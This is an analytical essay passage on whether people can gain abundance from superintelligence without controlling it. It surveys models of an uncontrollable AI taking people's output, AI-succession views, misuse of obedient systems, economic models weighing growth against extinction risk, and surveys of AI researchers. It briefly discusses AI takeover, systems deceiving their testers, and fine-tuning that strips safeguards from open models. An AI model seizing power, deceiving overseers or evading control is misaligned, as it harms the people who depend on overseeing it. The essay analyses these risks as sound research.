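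In the first case, people can still punish the AI for stealing zinc, and they will if punishing it would hurt them less than putting up with the theft. An AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but there are rival superintelligences nearby, and people can move their production to one that takes less. In the third case, there is only one AI, so people have no rival to move to. The AI still has a reason not to take everything, because it will want more zinc later and people left with nothing have little reason to produce it.

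In the second and third cases the AI compares one large theft with many small ones. Suppose it would gain 10 units of zinc by taking everything this year, or 6 units every year by taking a moderate share, and that after a total theft it could get only 2 units a year. Taking everything brings 4 extra units now and costs 4 in every later year. Restraint pays if the AI values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. In general, it holds back when

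δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is the gain from taking everything, T the yearly gain from moderate taking, s the yearly gain after people have fled or given up, and δ the value of next year's gain relative to this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient. He therefore warns against a proposal to build AI systems that care only about the short term. Its supporters hope that such systems would be less likely to seek power, but a powerful one would also have no reason to leave anything for later.

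In the last case, the AI has only one chance to steal. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance.

| Situation | What restrains the AI | What people get if it works |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Fear of sanctions | The market price |
| Rival AIs | People can leave | Moderate losses |
| One AI, no escape | Its stake in future output | Moderate losses, with no way out |
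| One chance to take | Nothing worth stealing | Payment in advance |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He says that human welfare worsens from case to case. Welfare does worsen as people lose first the power to punish and then the power to leave, but the formal payoffs in the last case, where the AI is also short-sighted, do not fit this pattern. People paid in advance get as much as they would under working laws, and even those the AI ignores do better than those it taxes.

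All of this assumes that the AI wants something people make. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even a party who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. A superintelligence might prefer to design spacecraft and let people dig for zinc. But people need food and land, which the AI could put to other uses. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their owners stopped breeding them once a lorry did the job for less than the price of the hay. Patience does not help, because a patient AI has more reason to spare productive people but also more reason to invest in machines that replace them. Thompson suggests that if the AI needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution, they could pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they would pay with.

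Even if the model is right, people could avoid ruin without reaching abundance. Thompson extends the third case to slavery, where a far-sighted owner would supply food, healthcare and education as long as they raised output. Under the model, though, abundance might also arrive without control. If a ruling AI raised human output a hundredfold and took nine-tenths of it, people would have ten times as much as before, which would count against the strict version of the dependence claim. But this abundance would last only while the AI needed people, and they would do better still in the first case, where they have a form of control because they can punish theft.

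### AI as heirs

The dependence argument assumes that the abundance should be for people. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will eventually succeed humanity, and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats advanced AI systems as descendants. He reasons that people in the distant future would also have values their ancestors would find strange, and that few parents think this entitles them to control their descendants forever.

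These views change what counts as a good outcome. On Sutton's view, a future full of flourishing machines and without people might be splendid, but it would not be abundance in the sense at issue, so it would not be a case of people getting the benefits without control. Someone who holds a succession view also needs a reason to think that the successors would be worthy. According to the orthogonality thesis, they might care about nothing but paperclips. They might also have no experiences at all, in which case nobody would enjoy what they built. Anyone who hopes for good successors therefore has a reason to influence which ones come into being. Children usually pick up a good deal from their parents without any special technique, but it is doubtful how much of this carries over to machines.

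Handing control to posthuman successors would not end the problem either. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that they would have to worry about their own successors, since each new and more powerful kind of mind could turn against the one before it.

### If institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt the first premise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend things as they are. They consider AI transformative and expect it to improve quickly, but think that how fast people and organizations change will determine its effects. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming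 that it leads to superintelligence. Their priorities are reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and they regard resilience as the most neglected defence.

If they are right, no machine will decide everything, and many benefits will depend more on whether institutions such as hospitals can reorganize their work than on whether anyone can switch off a superintelligence. AI has already delivered some benefits under ordinary management, while companies hold back some of their strongest models.

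MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that practical bottlenecks will prevent rapid progress. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, total research effort grows ten-million-fold once AI matches human researchers. Even after raising the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. This adjustment accounts for delays in laboratories better than delays in ministries and courts. They also argue that any country that waived permits and grew as fast as it could would soon have most of the world's industry, which would put pressure on other countries to do the same. That argument is plausible for factories in a desert but less so for a health service.

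Slow institutions would also provide a kind of control. If organizations decide when to adopt AI and can change their minds, people are still directing and correcting it, so abundance would arrive with the condition of human control met. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that competition could erode this control by pushing people to hand over more and more decisions. Resilience and reform would be sensible precautions against that too.

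### Whether control is enough

People could keep control of every AI system they built and still not get the benefits. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, attributes the danger of obedient systems in destructive hands to the power that superintelligence confers. Deep understanding of nature can be used to help or to harm. For example, information from a model about how viruses get past the immune system can help someone design a gene therapy or a pandemic.

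Nielsen uses Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on roughly 128,000 genomes, to illustrate how little a safeguard in a single system may achieve. Its developers left out viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and the model was very bad at producing human viruses. But they released the model openly, so other people can train it further on the missing viruses, and gene therapy researchers have a legitimate reason to do so. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open language model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. Nielsen compares aligning one AI to making matches safe. Societies deal with fire by changing the surroundings, through building materials, alarms and inspections, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

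Companies have a commercial reason to make their own products behave well, but much less reason to pay for safety measures that protect everyone, as a fire code does. Readers of Nielsen's talk made two good replies. The first was that an aligned superintelligence could foresee dangerous technologies and refuse to develop any that human institutions could not handle. This works only if every comparably powerful system also refuses, and Nielsen expects somebody to build one that doesn't. The second was that rogue systems would not need a new weapon if they already ran the robots and infrastructure people relied on. Nielsen accepts that technical alignment is necessary but objects to treating it as the whole task.

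The comparison with matches goes too far in one respect. Anyone can buy matches, while only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so safeguards on those models could work for a time. Once others can copy the models cheaply, Nielsen's argument becomes much stronger.

Keeping superintelligence in a few hands would reduce that danger but increase the risk of tyranny. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can desert them. A ruler with an automated army and civil service that followed every order would not have this problem. These machines would be under control in the narrow sense of doing exactly what their operator wished. Agar's morally educated AI would be less controllable but safer in this case, because it would probably refuse a malevolent owner's order to kill.

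A small lead could also become an overwhelming one. In a toy model from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies both grow as e^(t²), but one is a single unit of time ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times larger at time 1 and about 150 times larger at time 2. Whoever was ahead might then make their lead permanent by repeatedly copying one perfectly loyal AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that large gains could also make countries more willing to cooperate, because a smaller share of an enormous total may be worth more than a risky attempt to take everything.

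MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave their remaining problems to an aligned superintelligence. They disagree with a common "all or nothing" view, on which people either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and have it solve those problems. Some decisions, such as who may claim resources in space, could come in quick succession and be hard to reverse. They estimate that a century's worth of technological progress should more than double average incomes, and that robot labour could add much more, but the gains might go to a few owners of capital.

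AI systems may also have interests. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so companies may build vast numbers of minds without knowing whether they can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that developers would find it convenient to train AI systems to prefer servitude and to deny being sentient, whether or not they are. They compare this with how farmers have bred chickens, which have no say in the matter, to grow about four times faster than in the 1950s. If AI systems can suffer, perfect control could produce abundance for people while harming a much larger population of AI systems that could not object.

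Giving such minds rights might make control harder, since they would start from a stronger position if they wanted to take over. If each copy had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections. But minds that could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive people or seize power. Some ways of treating AI systems well might therefore also make people safer, while others would require people to accept more risk.

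### Necessity or better odds

The strict claim that people can benefit from a superintelligence only if they control it is too strong. A superintelligence that nobody could correct might still have generous aims, or might make people rich because it profited from their work. Neither outcome is likely enough to plan on, but nobody has ruled them out.

The milder version survives. Let p be the chance of lasting, shared abundance if people build superintelligence and lose control of it, and q the chance if they keep control. The strict claim is that p is zero. Thompson and the believers in benevolent machines give reasons to think p is above zero, but not that it is high. Nielsen, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, give reasons to think q is well below 100 per cent. Control improves the odds by q − p. If someone puts p at 10 per cent and q at 60 per cent, control adds 50 percentage points. Someone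 who also puts p at 10 per cent, but is convinced that the first government to control superintelligence would never share the proceeds, might put q at 30 per cent, so that control adds only 20 points. This person could do as much for abundance by working on who controls superintelligence as by working on how to keep it under human control.

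## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

People who think that control greatly improves the odds of lasting abundance still have to decide what to give up for it, usually time. Several philosophers and economists have put the benefits of AI and the chance of extinction into a single calculation, to work out how much risk is worth running or how long it is worth waiting. This supports the claim that optimism and concern are consistent, because the same calculation can include both large benefits and a serious risk of extinction without contradiction. It has no bearing on whether anyone's professed fears are sincere. The acceptable risk of killing everyone can be close to zero or above 90 per cent, depending on whose lives count and how much people gain from becoming richer.

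### What a delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates what humanity loses by settling space late. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If future civilizations ran simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be closer to 10²⁹ possible lives a second. For anyone who wants as many good lives as possible, this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

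Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that safety should take priority whenever it conflicts with speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up at most about one per cent of the available time. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point also loses one per cent of the future's expected value. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is far longer than any delay people could actually cause.

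The argument holds only if possible future people count and their lives add up with little discount for distance in time. It also applies only to temporary delays. A permanent ban would lose nearly the whole future, as extinction would, so a one-percentage-point chance that a pause becomes permanent would cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety.

Bostrom also considered people who care only about those already alive. For them, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a terrible loss but comparable to world poverty or disease. If some people now living might survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, the speed of development would matter a great deal, because they could die of old age while waiting. Bostrom returned to this case more than twenty years later.

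### Jones's stopping rule

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how long a society should keep using a technology that makes it richer and might kill everyone. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance δ of extinction in each year of use. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the welfare of a person who consumes c, and being dead counts as zero, expected welfare is proportional to

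e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of AI shrinks the first factor by a fraction δ. It enlarges the second by a fraction g × u′(c)c / u(c), where u′(c) is the extra welfare from a little more consumption. Society should carry on as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when they are equal:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

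Americans put the value of a life at around $10 million, judging by what they pay to avoid small risks of death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the average annual consumption of $40,000. If AI brings 10 per cent annual growth at a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption instead of six.

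How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a risk-aversion parameter, γ. When γ is 1, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year of life is then 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, after consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10 per cent a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

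When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This is also 6 today, but it reaches 10 when c is only 11/7, or 1.57. Growth delivers that in four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones's own table has the same results, and includes a third case:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth in consumption | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
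| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

So a society that agreed on every fact about AI could reasonably accept an extinction risk of one in three or one in twenty-five, depending on how much it valued being rich. The best choice also depends on the annual risk. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and the best choice is never to start. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

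The rule also implies that rich and poor people should disagree. When γ is 2, an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, and would accept 10 per cent growth at any annual extinction risk below 4 per cent. Someone with twice the average consumption would refuse any risk above about 0.8 per cent. This is a reason for caution about who gets to decide. The people who run AI companies are rich, so the rule implies that they should accept less risk than most people, but Jones's model leaves out the profits and fame that might offset their caution.

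### Infinite wealth and longer lives

The simple model compares adopting AI with having no growth at all. In a second model, Jones assumes that the economy would grow at 2 per cent a year without AI, and that society takes the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. He then asks how large that risk can be before society should refuse.

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would add little to a person's welfare, which is 7 − 1/c. Welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If the alternative were permanent stagnation, people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to move from 6 to 7. After allowing for discounting and mortality, Jones finds that ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls to one in fourteen.

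The falling value of extra money does not affect the case for longer lives. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the two are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". Jones supposes that AI halves mortality from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If the future is discounted at 1 per cent a year on top of mortality, this raises the value of a life by a third. That gain alone would make a 25 per cent risk of extinction worth accepting.

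| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and 200-year lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the extinction risk people will accept. If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate makes people more cautious, because extinction destroys more that they value. In one of Jones's examples with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. Part of that increase comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler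 case with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

These high limits hold only if people must take the gamble to get the longer lives. If weaker and safer AI can find many of the same cures, mortality falls whether or not people take the gamble, and most of the extra tolerance for risk disappears.

Jones acknowledges that the models leave out safety research, and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it will go. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to the calculation. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, which had been finding the best nearby answer instead of the best overall. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases. Jones has since written "How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?" (2025),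 according to the slides for Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

### A planner who cannot take control back

Jones treats the danger as over once AI has arrived safely. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add the possibility that an AI starts out well and goes wrong later. They divide the future with four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially aligned system fails to update its aims correctly as it and the world change (p₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

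p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who sets every probability at one half gets a 19 per cent risk of doom. Someone who thinks that arrival is certain, takeover is 80 per cent likely and each kind of failure has a 10 per cent chance gets 15 per cent. The two are about equally afraid, but the first gives only a 6 per cent chance to what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, an explosion of growth that benefits everyone, while the second gives it 65 per cent. We can therefore learn very little about a person's optimism from their estimate of the risk of doom.

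Growiec and Prettner then ask what a benevolent planner would choose for humanity. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might choose not to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would risk extinction for growth only if welfare could rise without limit as people got richer, the same assumption that produced Jones's highest figures. Even then, the planner would spend heavily on safety.

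Discounting matters here because extinction may come late. Growiec and Prettner add up welfare at each date, weighted by the chance that humans are still alive and discounted by how far away the date is. Suppose welfare stays constant and extinction is certain after 100 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, extinction reduces total discounted welfare by only about 5 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent at a rate of 0.5 per cent. A planner using the higher rate could therefore accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction in 100 years.

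Growiec and Prettner's model is awkward for the dependence claim. They argue that slow human decisions would hold the economy back, so growth explodes only if AI takes over and people can no longer interfere. The largest benefits then depend on alignment and also require people to lose control. If people keep control, growth is faster than today but doesn't explode. This result rests on an assumption about bottlenecks, not on observation of an automated economy. People might set the goals and check the results without approving every step. Even if Growiec and Prettner are right, a controlled economy growing somewhat faster than today's would eventually become very rich, and by their own figures for risk aversion, the extra wealth from an explosion would add little to welfare.

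Researchers using an economic model that weighs growth against extinction conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. The model supports the view that safety would be worth a high price, but the conclusion also needs evidence that spending more would make AI safer.

### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom's 2003 case for patience rested on the interests of people who do not exist yet. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He argues that for them, building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill them.

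If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, accidents and other causes would still kill about 0.07 per cent of people a year, so life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Assuming people now have an average of 40 years left, launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone would raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

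Launching now or never are not the only choices. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, while people go on dying. Let m₀ be the annual death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ the rate with it (1 in 1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the remaining risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

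This threshold is about 19 per cent if research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. It falls to 3.4 per cent if research removes half each year, because each extra month of waiting then reduces the risk by much more. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for different starting risks and the threshold calculated from the formula.

| Risk removed per year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
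|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety research progresses fairly slowly. Very good research finishes quickly, so a long wait isn't needed, and if research achieves almost nothing, more people die during the wait with almost no gain in safety.

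The willingness to gamble depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 per cent to 44. Someone who faces a 50 per cent risk and sees no prospect of safety progress should launch at once if they don't discount the future, but never if they discount it at this rate. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 72 per cent. Bostrom also allows for people valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, which makes them somewhat more cautious. Even so, someone who starts at 50 per cent and sees the danger shrink by a tenth each year should launch while there is still about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

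### Speed first, then a pause

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Until a system exists, researchers can only practise on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the next five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

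The first 1.3 years of a pause remove nearly half the risk, and the next five remove less than a quarter of what remains. The best pause therefore lasts 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, it is worth waiting 6.3 years.

This can make it worthwhile to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose advanced AI is due in ten years, and until then safety research removes 5 per cent of the risk a year. If the risk started at 20 per cent and people could choose their speed freely, they should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

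The advice assumes that rushing does not make the system more dangerous, that developers will know when they have reached the point where they should stop, and that they can then do so. A system that can deceive its testers might also make the expected burst of safety progress much smaller. If the burst never comes, people who hurried will have lost years of preparation. Bostrom concedes that nobody controls the timing, and that a developer with a lead over its rivals can pause more easily than one in a close race.

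With tests, developers can replace a fixed launch date with a rule, such as launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a given test 20 per cent of the time, so the tests expose very dangerous systems but barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Adding tests delays the average launch by almost two years in one scenario and brings it forward by two years in another. The expected outcome improves in each scenario, provided that the people in charge act on the results.

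Bostrom also warns that a pause might never end, and that a badly designed one could backfire. Work might move to military programmes or less careful countries, or better chips might accumulate during the pause and make the eventual jump in AI capabilities more sudden.

### Who takes the gamble

Bostrom's first model is based on average life expectancy, so it can favour a launch that kills most people. If a launch were certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, which the model counts as an improvement on the 40 expected without a launch. A note in the paper allows the probability of doom to be read as the expected share of people killed. The later models are less favourable to such a launch because in them extra years are worth less to people who already have many. But they still evaluate only what is best for people on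 average, and don't address whether anyone may impose the risk on those who refuse it.

People would also want superintelligence launched at different times. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner, though a healthy 20-year-old has good reason to object.

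Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits the many cases in which the best choice is not to delay. It fits less well where the risk is substantial and safety research works, because the same calculation then favours pauses that an accelerationist like Andreessen would reject. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader worried that people would quote it as a general case for speed. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people might be one component of a more complex view, and did not claim that it was the correct view by itself.

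The 2026 model reaches a different result from the 2003 paper almost entirely because it leaves out future generations. In the earlier paper, one percentage point of safety justified a delay of more than ten million years. In the 2026 model without discounting, at a risk of 20 per cent, it justifies a delay of about six months. Bostrom has not shown that the earlier argument was wrong, and he left the question of future generations for another paper. Anyone who gives those generations even modest weight will want to wait longer than the 2026 tables suggest, unless they think that waiting creates other dangers.

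### Growth that pays for safety

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner think that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk of catastrophe. Their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) starts from the danger of remaining at a risky level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a stage with a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 18 per cent if this takes 20 years, but under 10 per cent if faster progress shortens it to ten. Staying at that stage for ever would make catastrophe certain in the end. They give the example of a world thrown back to 1924, which might be safer at first but would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

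Their second argument is that safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, another holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for protection. Even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last, with good policy the overall risk can rise and then fall, as pollution has in some countries that became rich. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

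This is a good argument against trying to freeze technology as a whole. It applies less clearly to superintelligence, where much of the danger may come from a single step. Creating the first superintelligence sooner doesn't change the chance of disaster if that chance is fixed, but it makes disaster more likely if safety research needs time to catch up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of the latter case, in which protective measures improve at their own pace and speeding up everything else reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

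Rich societies may also fail to buy the safety they can afford. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the model, objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. The current AI race looks more like this than like a planner weighing safety against consumption. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This conclusion is compatible with slowing one technology while the rest of the economy grows.

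*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies the same distinction to AI. Risks such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them, while the creation of superintelligence is a single dangerous step. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from the other risks, so delaying it leaves people exposed for longer. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Delay would then reduce the total risk as long as the other risks added up to less than about 1 per cent a year.

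The combined risk from natural disasters is far below that, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent a year. If delay is dangerous, the danger must come from war, engineered diseases and other human inventions, and the risk from these is much harder to estimate.

McAleese's guess that waiting reduces the risk by one percentage point a year leads to opposite conclusions in two of these models. Someone who wants to minimize existential risk, and who thinks the other dangers are small, would have good reason to wait for decades. Bostrom's 2026 model, applied to the interests of people alive today, favors launching immediately if the risk is 50 per cent, because waiting at that level is worthwhile only if it removes about 1.2 points a year.

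### Numbers nobody has

All these models need an estimate of how much a year of work will improve safety, and there is very little evidence on it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in terms of catastrophes avoided. Gan describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory has 30 months to develop a very powerful system and must cut its danger by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings, to stay under a monthly limit on risk. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, and each halving took 2.9 months, it would need about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, it would need about 34 months and miss the deadline. An estimate of that productivity could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and Gan's starting figures are themselves a forecasting group's judgements.

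The size of the benefits is also an assumption. Nobody has evidence that superintelligence would raise consumption by 10 per cent a year or give people 1,400-year lives, and most of the models assume that the good outcome reaches everyone. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes how output might soar without benefiting everyone. In this thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, but competition favours firms that reinvest everything and pay out as little as possible. Machines bid up the price of energy and land, and people with a tiny share of an enormous economy cannot afford food. Pueyo assumes an extreme free market with almost no political resistance, so the scenario is more a warning than a forecast. But a government using Jones's rule would have to base it on growth in people's consumption, which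 could be far lower than growth in output.

Finally, the models usually assume that the decision-maker weighs everybody's interests, but in practice developers and governments with rivals decide. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to take larger risks. Better safety techniques might make a launch less dangerous but also tempt such an actor to launch sooner, so Binder warns that spreading these techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

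## Surveys and experiments on how people combine hope and worry

The economic models assume a decision-maker who can consider both a huge benefit and a serious chance of extinction. Surveys suggest that many AI researchers do this, but psychological experiments suggest that it doesn't come naturally, because people tend to infer that a useful technology is safe and that a dangerous one isn't much use.

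### AI researchers in 2023

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, meaning that unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

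This format lets people express hope and fear together, and 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Most respondents (68.3 per cent) thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but 48.4 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Among the pessimists, 58.6 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

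Multiplied together, the two figures for optimists imply that about a third of all respondents expected AI to go well but also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. In the whole sample, 57.8 per cent gave such an outcome at least that chance, so more than half of the worried researchers were optimists.

Many of the optimists must also have wanted more safety research. Seventy per cent of the researchers who answered a question about such research thought that society should give it a higher priority. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, about 38 per cent of researchers would be optimists who wanted more safety research. But the question defined safety research broadly, including policy work on spreading AI's benefits, and didn't mention any trade-offs. Researchers agreed much less about the pace of AI progress, which does involve trade-offs. When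 asked what speed would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose slower, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster.

### How far to trust the 5 per cent

Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey, though it offered them $50 each. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance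 that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as everybody else's.

People who had barely considered the matter gave the same answer, which is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. But this also makes the result weaker as an expert judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled researchers had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

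Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raises other objections in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The six venues did not include the leading ones for AI ethics. Mitchell ignored an invitation to take part and suspects that busy senior people often do the same, which would leave a more junior sample.

Question wording may be a bigger problem than the choice of respondents. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 when the question was about future AI advances causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. Those figures rose to 10 and 19.4 per cent when it was about people's inability to control AI causing either outcome. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, because any disaster caused by losing control of AI is also a disaster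 caused by AI. Perhaps the mention of control reminded respondents of a danger they had overlooked. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study of college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

In one of Jones's examples, the highest acceptable risk was 7.1 per cent, so whether the risk was 5 or 10 per cent would determine whether it was acceptable. But even if an optimistic researcher says 5 per cent and means only "a small chance that I can't dismiss", the answer shows that an optimist can take the danger seriously.

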